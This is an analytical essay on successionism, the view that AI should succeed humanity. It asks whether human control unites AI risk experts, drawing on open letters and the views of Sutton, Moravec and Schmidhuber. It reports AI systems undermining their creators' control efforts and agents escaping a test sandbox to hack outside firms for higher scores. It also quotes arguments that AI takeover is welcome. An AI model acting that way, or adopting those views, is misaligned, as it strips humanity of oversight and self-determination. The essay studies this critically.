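# Successionism as dissent from human control among AI experts

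## What successionism is and which claim it challenges

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, good or even required for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place as steward of the future. The steward here is whoever makes the decisions that determine how the long-term future goes. Humans hold that position now, insofar as anyone does.

Successionism has only recently reached general readers. David A. Price called people who hold this view the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore summarised in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. Some successionist texts come from founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022 and advocates developing AI as fast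 as possible.

Some eminent AI researchers are successionists, and their views challenge one account of the experts who warn about severe harm from advanced AI. On that account, these experts share a single unifying value, that humans should stay in control. Richard Sutton, for example, won the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, and is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton proposed at a University of Toronto conference in 2023 that humans should not resist the rise of AI, and suggested that AI systems might one day assert their place as our "successors". How much such dissent weakens the account depends partly on what sort of group the account describes.

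### What makes experts an epistemic community

The claim uses vocabulary from the study of international relations. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members also share four things, and the scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer, one of the cases in that issue, can illustrate each.

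1. Principled beliefs: the values that give members a reason to act. The ozone scientists thought that people and ecosystems deserve protection from the ultraviolet radiation that the layer blocks.
2. Causal beliefs: an account of what produces the problem, and so of what would reduce it. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone.
3. Notions of validity: the members' own standards for weighing and accepting knowledge. Atmospheric measurements count as evidence, and a manufacturer's assurance does not.
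4. A common policy enterprise: practices that members direct at the problem. In this case they advised governments on restricting the chemicals.

Haas wrote that members pursue the policy enterprise "presumably out of the conviction that human welfare will be enhanced". A successionist who is content to see AI outlast humanity could agree with AI risk experts on every causal question and still not fit that description.

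Principled beliefs do much of the work of telling an epistemic community from its neighbours. Haas sorted groups by whether their members share causal beliefs and whether they share principled ones:

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs shared | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| Principled beliefs not shared | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and their coalitions |

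In this scheme, economists as a whole are a profession. Keynesian economists, who share policy preferences as well as methods, may be an epistemic community within it. In the politics of whaling, the cetologists were the epistemic community, the industry's managers were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Haas also discussed natural scientists who joined the campaign against pollution in the Mediterranean. They shared some of the ecological community's beliefs, but not its full set of values and causal beliefs, and he treated them as allies, not members.

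Governments turn to epistemic communities when they do not understand a problem well enough to know where their own interests lie. In nuclear arms control, for example, leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that theories and models from an American epistemic community therefore shaped their expectations of such a war. Officials who must judge whether AI could end human control of the future are in a similar position.

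Shared values affect how useful such advice is to governments. An adviser has career reasons to recommend what a minister already prefers. Haas argued that shared causal and principled beliefs can together outweigh that pressure, and that the members' networks discourage them from recanting later. He also observed that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments have tended to settle issues more on political grounds than on technical ones. He was writing about experts in general and did not say that disagreement over values does the same damage as disagreement over evidence. But that is a fair inference, because a government that hears one prize-winning researcher call the end of human control a catastrophe and another call it progress can pick the expert whose view suits it.

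*The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), which applies the epistemic-community framework to space debris, restates another of Haas's conditions, that a community's proposals must derive strictly from expert knowledge or it loses its authority. Experts who appeal to human control therefore have to show how AI might remove it, as well as agree that it is valuable. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee influence. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish concluded that the AI safety community had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to win lasting influence because great-power competition constrained it.

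According to the space-debris paper, the scholar Claire Dunlop complains that Haas puts great weight on shared beliefs and makes no allowance for them to change. The special issue offers some evidence against her. In it, Raymond Hopkins traced how the beliefs of food-aid specialists changed and linked those changes to reforms of the food-aid system. Haas also expected intense internal debate, at least about the knowledge base. AI experts can therefore disagree and still be an epistemic community, though disagreement about the value that gives them a reason to act is harder to reconcile with this.

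### Three meanings of human control

"Humans should stay in control" can express three different demands. The most modest is for operational control, which means that people can direct, correct or shut down a particular AI system. Most writing on the subject is about this kind of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature and found that authors frequently treat loss of control as a failure to constrain the AI itself, often without first explaining what control is.

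They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already settled, and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. Applied to humanity as a whole over the long term, this definition comes close to collective self-determination, in which humanity decides its own future, including whether ever to hand power to AI.

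Operational control of AI systems and collective self-determination can exist without each other. Chin and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states depend less and less on human preferences until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This can happen without any machine rebelling. Every operator might still have a working off switch, but find that using it would mean giving up too much. Chin and colleagues also think that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

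Permanent human rule is a much stronger demand than the other two, and neither of them implies it. It requires humans to hold final authority over AI forever, however good AI becomes.

An engineer who designs the controls for a city's water supply might insist on a manual override for every AI system in the plant, because nobody yet knows how far to trust these systems. She might also believe that no company or government may hand humanity's future to machines unless humanity agrees. Yet she might not object if, centuries from now, AI systems had shown better judgement than any human institution and people freely chose to give them the last word. This engineer accepts operational control and collective self-determination but rejects permanent human rule. One difficulty with her position is that an irreversible choice would bind people not yet born, who would have no say in it.

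Parts of this position appear in Sutton's remarks. Rifat reports that Sutton did not want unrestricted autonomy for every AI system, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception. In a 2025 interview, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people should want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed". But Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces a passage of Price's essay in which Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. That comparison is hard to reconcile with operational control of the most advanced systems.

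A person may also doubt that control is good. Nyholm, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good while control over other people is slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. Vacek replied that limited but considerable control remains desirable. Their exchange applies to both operational control and permanent human rule, and it depends on whether AI systems are, or could become, beings that can be wronged by being controlled.

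### Four attitudes to succession

People can predict that AI will succeed humanity and still dread it. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used a July 2025 lecture in Shanghai, titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", to warn of an AI takeover. Patel is a clearer example of someone who predicts succession without being a successionist. When Sutton argued that succession is inevitable, Patel said that he agreed with every step of the argument and with its implication, but he objected to the conclusion that people should feel comfortable. He said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind to expect. He wanted to alter the course of AI so that the change is good for humans.

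At minimum, a successionist accepts succession, finding the prospect tolerable and seeing no need to fight it, whether or not they hope for it. When Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his answer by saying he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

Welcoming succession means hoping for it or taking pride in it. In the abstract for his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, one to embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He is making a recommendation as well as a forecast, and the forecast alone does not justify the recommendation.

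Some successionists go further and consider succession a duty. Landymore describes proponents who believe humanity should create AI lifeforms whatever the consequences, even if these surpass and eliminate their makers. People who see succession as a duty must regard refusing it as wrong, whereas those who merely welcome it can respect a refusal. Successionists who argue from duty often accuse their opponents of speciesism, or giving beings more moral weight merely because of their species.

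Any of these endorsements can carry conditions. The writer Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should want it, rather than themselves, to determine the future. Someone who would welcome only a worthy successor could consider most of the AI systems that companies might build unfit, and therefore support strict safety rules.

### What would happen to humans

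Attitudes to succession also concern very different outcomes. Price's essay, in Landymore's summary, covers people who are fairly relaxed about the subjugation, replacement or extermination of humanity. Succession could mean that humans go extinct, that they survive, perhaps in comfort, while AI makes the important decisions, or that they merge with machines so thoroughly that their descendants are partly or wholly artificial.

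Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways an AI takeover could disempower people. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A disenfranchised humanity could still be healthy, rich and free in daily life. Successionists and their critics disagree about whether it would have lost anything of great value.

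If humans merge with AI, it is an open question whether anyone has been succeeded. Sutton counts this as succession, since he predicts succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans". He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as part of humanity, as offspring whose achievements we celebrate, or as strangers who should horrify us. A critic can fairly answer that calling AIs our offspring doesn't change how they will treat us. Patel made a related point when he said that the Nazis were humans too, and that kinship would be a poor reason to give them power.

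A handover is the transfer of decisive power over the future from humans to AI, whether humans choose it, drift into it or have it forced on them. How it happens can matter as much as the result. The engineer's imagined vote is a chosen handover, the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is drift, and domination in Bales's sense would be force. The same person can welcome a chosen merger with machines, accept a peaceful loss of power, and regard extinction by force as the worst crime possible. Calling that person a successionist is accurate, but it leaves out which kinds of handover they accept and which they oppose.

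### Who counts as an AI risk expert

An AI risk expert is someone with recognised expertise who works on severe harms from advanced AI. The boundaries of this group are disputed. Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety community exists but its impact is uncertain* compares joining the AI safety community to being a progressive or a conservative, because members share a concern and have no formal membership. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, nevertheless argued that the overlapping groups form one coherent epistemic community with clearly defined shared values. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that Ahmed and colleagues also found a risk of monoculture, along with close-knit networks and shared jargon that help give the community its influence. Apparent agreement on values within such a network may partly reflect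 who is admitted to it.

An earlier application of Haas's framework, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), covered the AI community much more broadly, including its campaigns over military uses and company managers' decisions. Whether Sutton belongs to the community depends on how it is defined. He is plainly an expert on AI, so in Haas's terms he belongs to the profession. But it is doubtful that he belongs to the community of those who warn. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that fear of AI is exaggerated and that people and organisations who benefit from it stoke it. Risk researchers who take the dangers seriously and would still accept a worthy successor are harder to set aside, because they dissent from within that community.

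## The case that human control unites AI risk experts

AI risk experts disagree about when AI will outperform people at most tasks, whether AI systems could ever deserve moral consideration, and how tightly governments should regulate the companies that build them. These disagreements are compatible with the claim that human control unites the experts. In its strongest form, the claim is that they all want humans to keep the power to decide, whatever else they want from AI.

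People with conflicting goals have a practical reason to agree on human control. Someone who wants AI to end all suffering and someone who wants it to leave traditional ways of life alone may not both get what they want. But as long as humans decide, each can still hope to win the argument, or to correct the mistake if the other side wins. Similarly, a family arguing over whether to sell its house can agree not to sell it during the argument. This reason is weaker for someone confident that AI would decide better than any human, because they have less to gain from keeping the question open.

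Evidence for the claim comes mainly from texts that experts have signed or written together. The six main texts date from 2023 to 2026 and do not all support the same sense of human control.

### Opposition to extinction

The oldest is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories agree that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they class that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern.

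The signatories are a varied group. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the chief executives of top AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and three Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such AI companies are on course to kill everyone, also signed. So did the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, who disagreed for decades about consciousness, and researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Another signatory is Emanuel Adler, whose study of nuclear arms control helped develop the idea of an epistemic community.

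But a person can want to avoid extinction without wanting humans to stay in control. Someone could sign this sentence and be content for AI to make every important decision, provided that people lived comfortably under it. The sentence also does not specify whose extinction it means. Most readers will have assumed humanity's, but someone who regards AI systems as humanity's offspring might think that the lineage continues as long as those systems survive.

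The statement therefore doesn't directly support operational control or permanent human rule. It lends some indirect support to collective self-determination, because humanity has to survive to decide its own future. It also conflicts with the most extreme successionist position, that people should be at peace with AI wiping humanity out.

### Control over AI systems

Later texts deal with control directly. In July 2025, Chinese and international scientists met in Shanghai for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reproduces the statement they signed. Its first signatories are Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University. The signatories warned that some AI systems already show the "capability and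 propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that the signatories called for red lines that AI must not cross and for research on systems that are safe by design. Participants in the same series had already warned of "loss of human control" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

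The Shanghai scientists want to protect operational control. They worry about AI systems that resist the people who build them. The Chinese title of their statement presents human control and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) as ways to safeguard human wellbeing. A signatory who values control only for that reason could accept less of it if people would clearly be better off. So the statement leaves open whether humans should rule permanently.

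The International AI Safety Report 2026, whose lead author is Bengio, uses "loss of control" in much the same sense. Chin and colleagues cite it as an example of the phrase meaning that AI systems operate outside human control. The report reviews scientific evidence, so contributing to it shows that an expert takes this possibility seriously, which is closer to what Haas calls a causal belief than to a principled one.

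The fourth text came out of a conference Singapore hosted in May 2026, where experts agreed on priorities for technical AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They want tests that still work when a model can distinguish testing from real use, and clear red lines for capabilities and behaviour that undermine control. They also want ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

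A companion document sets out ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as produce text. Two of the principles are that people should be able to interrupt agents and should oversee them. All ten concern operational control, and successionists could support most of them, because even people who want AI to inherit the future have reason to want today's agents to stop on command.

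Companies' safety policies address the same kind of control. Chin and colleagues list Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company NAVER among the developers whose policies cover loss of control or AI that could undermine it. xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of AI risk, alongside malicious use. The companies' agreement is notable because they compete with each other, but a company also has a commercial reason to want products that follow instructions, whatever it thinks about the long-term future.

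### Conditions for building superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is about what companies may build in the first place. The Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, launched it on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions hold:

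1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The first condition supports operational control and the second supports collective self-determination. Both must be met before the prohibition can be lifted. Suppose most people came to want a worthy successor, but scientists agreed that nobody could control it. The second condition would be met but not the first, so the prohibition would stay in place. A person who thinks humanity should be free to hand over power, even to an AI it could never control again, therefore has a reason not to sign.

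The statement still doesn't call for permanent human rule, because the prohibition could end. Bloomberg described it as a call for a ban, as did Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, rejects that description. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

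Other signatories' comments show that people who accept the two conditions can still disagree about whether superintelligence is a good goal. Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he at least allows that the world might one day build it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Both men signed despite this disagreement, as the strongest form of the claim predicts.

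The signatories also span a wide political range, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. However, most of the signatories, including most of the famous ones, are not AI risk experts. Their support suggests that the conditions appeal to people in general, but the claim is about experts, so the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and Russell matter more than the total.

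"Public buy-in" is also vague. The statement does not specify which public must agree, how large a majority is needed, or who would judge. Hardin reports a poll by the Institute in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But collective self-determination requires the consent of humanity, which even a very large American majority could not give on its behalf.

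Some supporters go further than the statement does. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". The Institute also promotes a Pro-Human AI Declaration from March 2026, which it sums up as a demand that AI serve humanity, never the reverse. This language comes close to endorsing permanent human rule. But the declaration's backers are conservative, progressive and civil-society groups, so it is weak evidence of what AI risk experts want.

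### The ability to slow down

The most recent of the six texts is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It opens with the possibility that AI companies will soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter.

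The signatories make a modest request. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want Washington to help create the means of slowing AI down, in case that ever proves necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. They argue that no company or country can slow development on its own, so the US government should back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to slow it jointly.

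This partly supports collective self-determination, because if humanity cannot slow AI down, it may not have time to decide whether to hand over power before the outcome is fixed. But the letter concerns the speed of development, and being able to slow down does not give humanity a say in where development leads. The request also does not imply that humans should hold final authority forever, since an employee who hoped for a worthy successor could sign to gain time to build one properly.

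According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), the letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. Amodei was one of them. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, and Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever.

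The signatories know the technology well, and some of them might profit from building it quickly, so their support for a way to slow down carries weight. But signing did not oblige anyone to slow down. A company that fears losing to its rivals can sincerely want a way for everyone to slow down together and still race until one exists.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed, on 21 July, that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", because society needs time to harden itself against new capabilities. People with very different hopes for the long-term future can share this reason for wanting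 more time.

### What humanity needs in order to be in control

These texts call for control without spelling out what humanity as a whole would need in order to have it. Chin and colleagues try to do this. Building on their definition of control as setting and achieving goals, they distinguish the entity that sets a goal, which can be a person, a company or humanity as a whole, from the system that the entity uses to achieve it. Control then has four requirements:

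- **Goal-setting.** The entity must be able to set goals and to keep revising them.
- **A control loop.** The system must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- **Requisite variety.** The system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, and to do so in time.
- **Goal alignment.** The parts of the system must not pursue goals that conflict too much with the overall goal or with each other.

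A town that wants clean drinking water illustrates all four. The council must be able to choose this goal and later change it. The waterworks must detect contamination, choose a treatment and apply it. The waterworks must also have enough capacity to cope with a flood. The contractor who runs it must not care so much about cutting costs that water quality suffers. If any of these fails, the town is no longer fully in control of its water, even though nobody has taken control from it.

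An entity can lose the first requirement entirely, for example by ceasing to exist or by becoming unable to come together and choose. It can also lose the ability to set goals in one area or to change its existing goals, or it can give up setting goals voluntarily. By this reasoning, successionism is one way humanity could give up setting its own goals. If people accepted a permanent handover, they would make one last decision about the long-term future and give up the later ones. Humanity would have lost control in this sense even if the successor treated everyone well.

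A successionist might reply that choosing a good successor is itself a use of control, because humanity sets a goal and achieves it. This is true on the day of the handover. But control in Chin and colleagues' sense requires the ability to reset one's goals, and people who regretted a permanent handover could not reverse it. If they could, humanity would still hold the final decision and would not have handed over power. The definition does not show that losing control in this way would be bad, since someone could accept all of it and still think the successor would choose better goals.

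Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A government could use AI to strengthen its hold over a country while its citizens lose control of their own lives. "Humans should stay in control" does not specify which humans, so two experts could agree with that statement but disagree about whether a government or company with that much power would satisfy it.

AI can also cause people to lose control without gaining any itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges would become less able to reach fair verdicts, but no AI would be running the courts, so this loss of control has nothing to do with succession.

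Some scholars doubt that humanity has much control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Lee, who argues that we never had control, and Watson and Brezovec, who think that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that we have control, though an imperfect kind, when we can observe a system and shape its conditions so that it reliably moves towards a desired outcome. If the sceptics are right about humanity as a whole, collective self-determination is something to build as well as protect, but experts could still share it as a value.

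### Successionists among the signatories

The six texts are less independent than they may appear, because many of the same people worked on several of them. Bengio contributed to all of them except "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from company employees. Russell signed two and helped to steer the Singapore conference, and Amodei and Sutskever signed both the first text and the last.

The 2023 statement is the best place to look for people with successionist sympathies, because the Center for AI Safety publishes a long list of names. Several people whom readers might associate with succession are on it:

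- Martin Rees, a British cosmologist who has predicted that machine intelligence will outlast the human kind.
- Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that humans will merge with AI.
- Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the term "speciesism".
- Paul Christiano and Joseph Carlsmith, researchers on AI risk who have both written about whether AI systems with different values from ours could be good successors.

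None of these people contradicted themselves by signing. A person can predict succession and dread it, or oppose extinction while hoping for a merger or a slow, voluntary handover. Singer can object to speciesism without having to support replacing humans with AI. The 2023 statement can unite people who disagree about succession partly because it doesn't mention the subject.

The several hundred names displayed on the page do not include five other people who come up in debates about succession: Sutton, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Their absence is weak evidence about their views, because the page has more names behind a button and people don't sign letters for many reasons, including never having received them.

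Bostrom's case shows how little a missing name can prove. He signed an earlier open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), including Rees, also signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton and shared the Turing Award with him, signed the 2023 statement. Sutton may never have considered signing, but his remarks that year about not resisting AI's rise suggest that he and Barto disagree about the risk, about what is worth protecting, or both. If they do, it is unlikely to be because only one of them understands the technology.

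We can learn less about these people from the later texts. Hardin names none of them as supporters of the superintelligence statement, but mentions only a few dozen of its many signatories. None of these people contributed to the Singapore priorities. "Pacing the Frontier" is not evidence of what academics such as Rees and Bostrom think, because its signatories all work at AI companies.

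## Moravec and Schmidhuber: machines as humanity's descendants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on deep learning, both expect machines to outgrow humanity and are cheerful about it. Moravec is cheerful because he thinks the machines will be our children, a comparison Sutton also makes. If the comparison holds, people who want humans to control the future forever are like parents who won't let a grown child leave home.

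### From genes to culture to machines

Moravec made his case to general readers in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). It begins with the observation that humans inherit culture as well as genes. Culture, in his sense, is the information that people keep outside their genes, in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Passages from *Mind Children* in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* supply the next steps:

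1. Culture evolves faster than genes do, and inventions such as movable type have sped it up further.
2. Culture still depends on human beings, but every year machines do more of the work of maintaining it.
3. Machines will eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
4. From then on, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and it no longer needs humans or their genes.

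Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a phrase he also used in the title of a 1989 book chapter, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*. He wrote that our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

Moravec explained the calculation behind his dates in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). By comparing the human retina with computer programs that do similar visual processing, he estimated that emulating a brain would take a million personal computers. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate it would grow a millionfold in about forty years, and a single personal computer would match a brain, so he expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. The cheap general-purpose robots he expected by 2010 did not arrive on time, but his argument depends only on machines reaching human ability eventually.

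The fourth step is more open to doubt. On Memetics' *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* discusses a paper on cultural transmission which concludes that culture does not become independent of genetic evolution. But that paper is about human behaviour, and genes can keep influencing culture as long as they build the brains that carry it. Moravec could reply that a culture of machines would have no such brains.

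Even if all four steps are right, they only describe what will happen. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec explains why this prospect does not alarm him. He considers intelligent machines inevitable, barring cataclysms, because each advance is likely to benefit the people who make, sell and use them. The machines could then quickly "displace us from existence", but he sees them as "ourselves in more potent form" and as humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He concludes that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

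In that last remark, Moravec goes beyond accepting or welcoming succession. He thinks humanity ought to make way, which makes succession something close to a duty. He was also happy to speed it up. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay by an opponent of successionism, quotes a 1989 article in which he called himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and suggests how to help the process along.

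Moravec's evolutionary story doesn't establish that humans have a duty to make way for machines. Even if culture could continue without humans, they might still have every right to stay. To argue for the duty, Moravec needs to compare machines to children, because most people already believe that parents should help their children and eventually let them take over.

### What would happen to biological humans

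Moravec expected people to have a long and pleasant retirement before they disappeared. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he described robots taking over nearly all paid work. Governments would tax the companies that robots ran, pay the money out as pensions, and lower the retirement age until it reached birth. He cited Switzerland and the oil-rich Gulf states as contented societies that already came close to this life.

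Only people would have the vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy serving. The voters' main job would be to make sure robot companies kept paying for the voters' pensions. He wanted engineers to build corporate law, perhaps all of it, into the companies' software, including human rights and antitrust rules. Further clauses would make law-abiding companies suppress any that went rogue.

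These are proposals for operational control, and the AI risk experts who want people to be able to oversee and interrupt AI agents could support many of them. However, Moravec also expected the companies to model human psychology very accurately and steer people with subtle cues, as adults redirect toddlers. If the companies can steer voters this easily, voters may soon lose control of them.

Moravec proposed limits on how far people living on Earth could enhance themselves. Anyone who wanted more, for example to become a robot, would have to give up their legal standing as a human, their pension, their vote and their home on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom in space and enough money to settle there. Moravec called these emigrants Exes, a name he also gave to robot companies that had outlived their parent firms.

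Moravec expected the retirement to end eventually. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile by the science fiction writer Charles Platt, he conceded that the system of robot companies was unstable. He imagined a company going out of business and leaving its research division unsupervised in space. Its machines would improve much faster than those on Earth and would in time be tempted to use the planet themselves. Moravec told Platt that he didn't think humanity would last long under these conditions, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless".

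In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec wrote that Exes who failed to keep up with their neighbours were likely to be "eaten", meaning that a stronger entity would reuse their matter, energy and useful thoughts. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who waited too long before going to space.

Moravec did offer one consolation, that beings absorbed by machine minds might live on as simulations without noticing any change. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* reproduces part of a book Moravec was then writing, which describes these minds expanding through space and memorising whatever they consume. The idea would console only someone who believes that a copy of a person is that person. The machines would also have to choose to keep the copies running, and the simulated people could not force them to.

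In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares visions like Moravec's to religious stories in which paradise follows upheaval. The parallel may help explain why such visions attract people, but it doesn't show whether the visions are true.

### Schmidhuber's expanding civilisation

Schmidhuber also expects AI to outgrow us, but mostly away from Earth. He notes in an essay for Scientific American, *Falling Walls*, that Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots. He therefore expects AI systems that invent their own goals to go into space, where most of the resources are.

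Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that Schmidhuber predicted at a 2016 event that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. He expected AI to have colonised the galaxy a few million years later. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* quotes a shorter estimate of a few hundred thousand years, assuming AIs travel by radio at the speed of light. The Futurism headline gets his timetable wrong, since in both versions the expansion only begins this century.

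Some of his remarks are purely predictions, such as "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear," in the TelecomTV piece. Others express acceptance, as when he told the 2016 audience that humans would not play a big role in space, "but that's ok".

Schmidhuber has also welcomed the prospect outright. In a 2017 Deutsche Telekom interview, *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that staying at the summit of creation may not be desirable for humans, and that people "should be delighted" to be part of a process that takes the universe to a higher level of complexity. He described AI colonising the Milky Way as "amazing and wonderful and exciting". Google co-founder Larry Page holds a similar view, that digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution.

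Greater complexity isn't obviously a reason for delight. A tax code can become more complex every year without getting better. If complexity matters because it brings new kinds of thought, experience or beauty, then those are what make the future good, and a very complex galaxy might contain none of them.

Schmidhuber predicts, accepts and welcomes succession. He comes closest to calling it a duty when he says that people building AI are giving the universe a helping hand, but this doesn't imply that they are obliged to help.

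Schmidhuber is less worried than Moravec about what the machines would do to us. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he argued that beings take most interest in others like themselves, as politicians do in politicians and frogs in frogs, so superintelligent AIs will be interested mostly in each other. He added that people are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

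Schmidhuber's comparison with ants is less reassuring than he suggests. Builders who pour concrete over an anthill bear the ants no ill will and may not even know the anthill is there. Humans have also driven many species to extinction while wanting only their land. Schmidhuber's better argument is that AI will find far more resources in space, so it will have little reason to fight over Earth. But this applies only once AI has left, and until then it would need energy and materials from the same planet as everyone else. Moravec also expected machines to go into space for its resources, but he thought they would come back for Earth.

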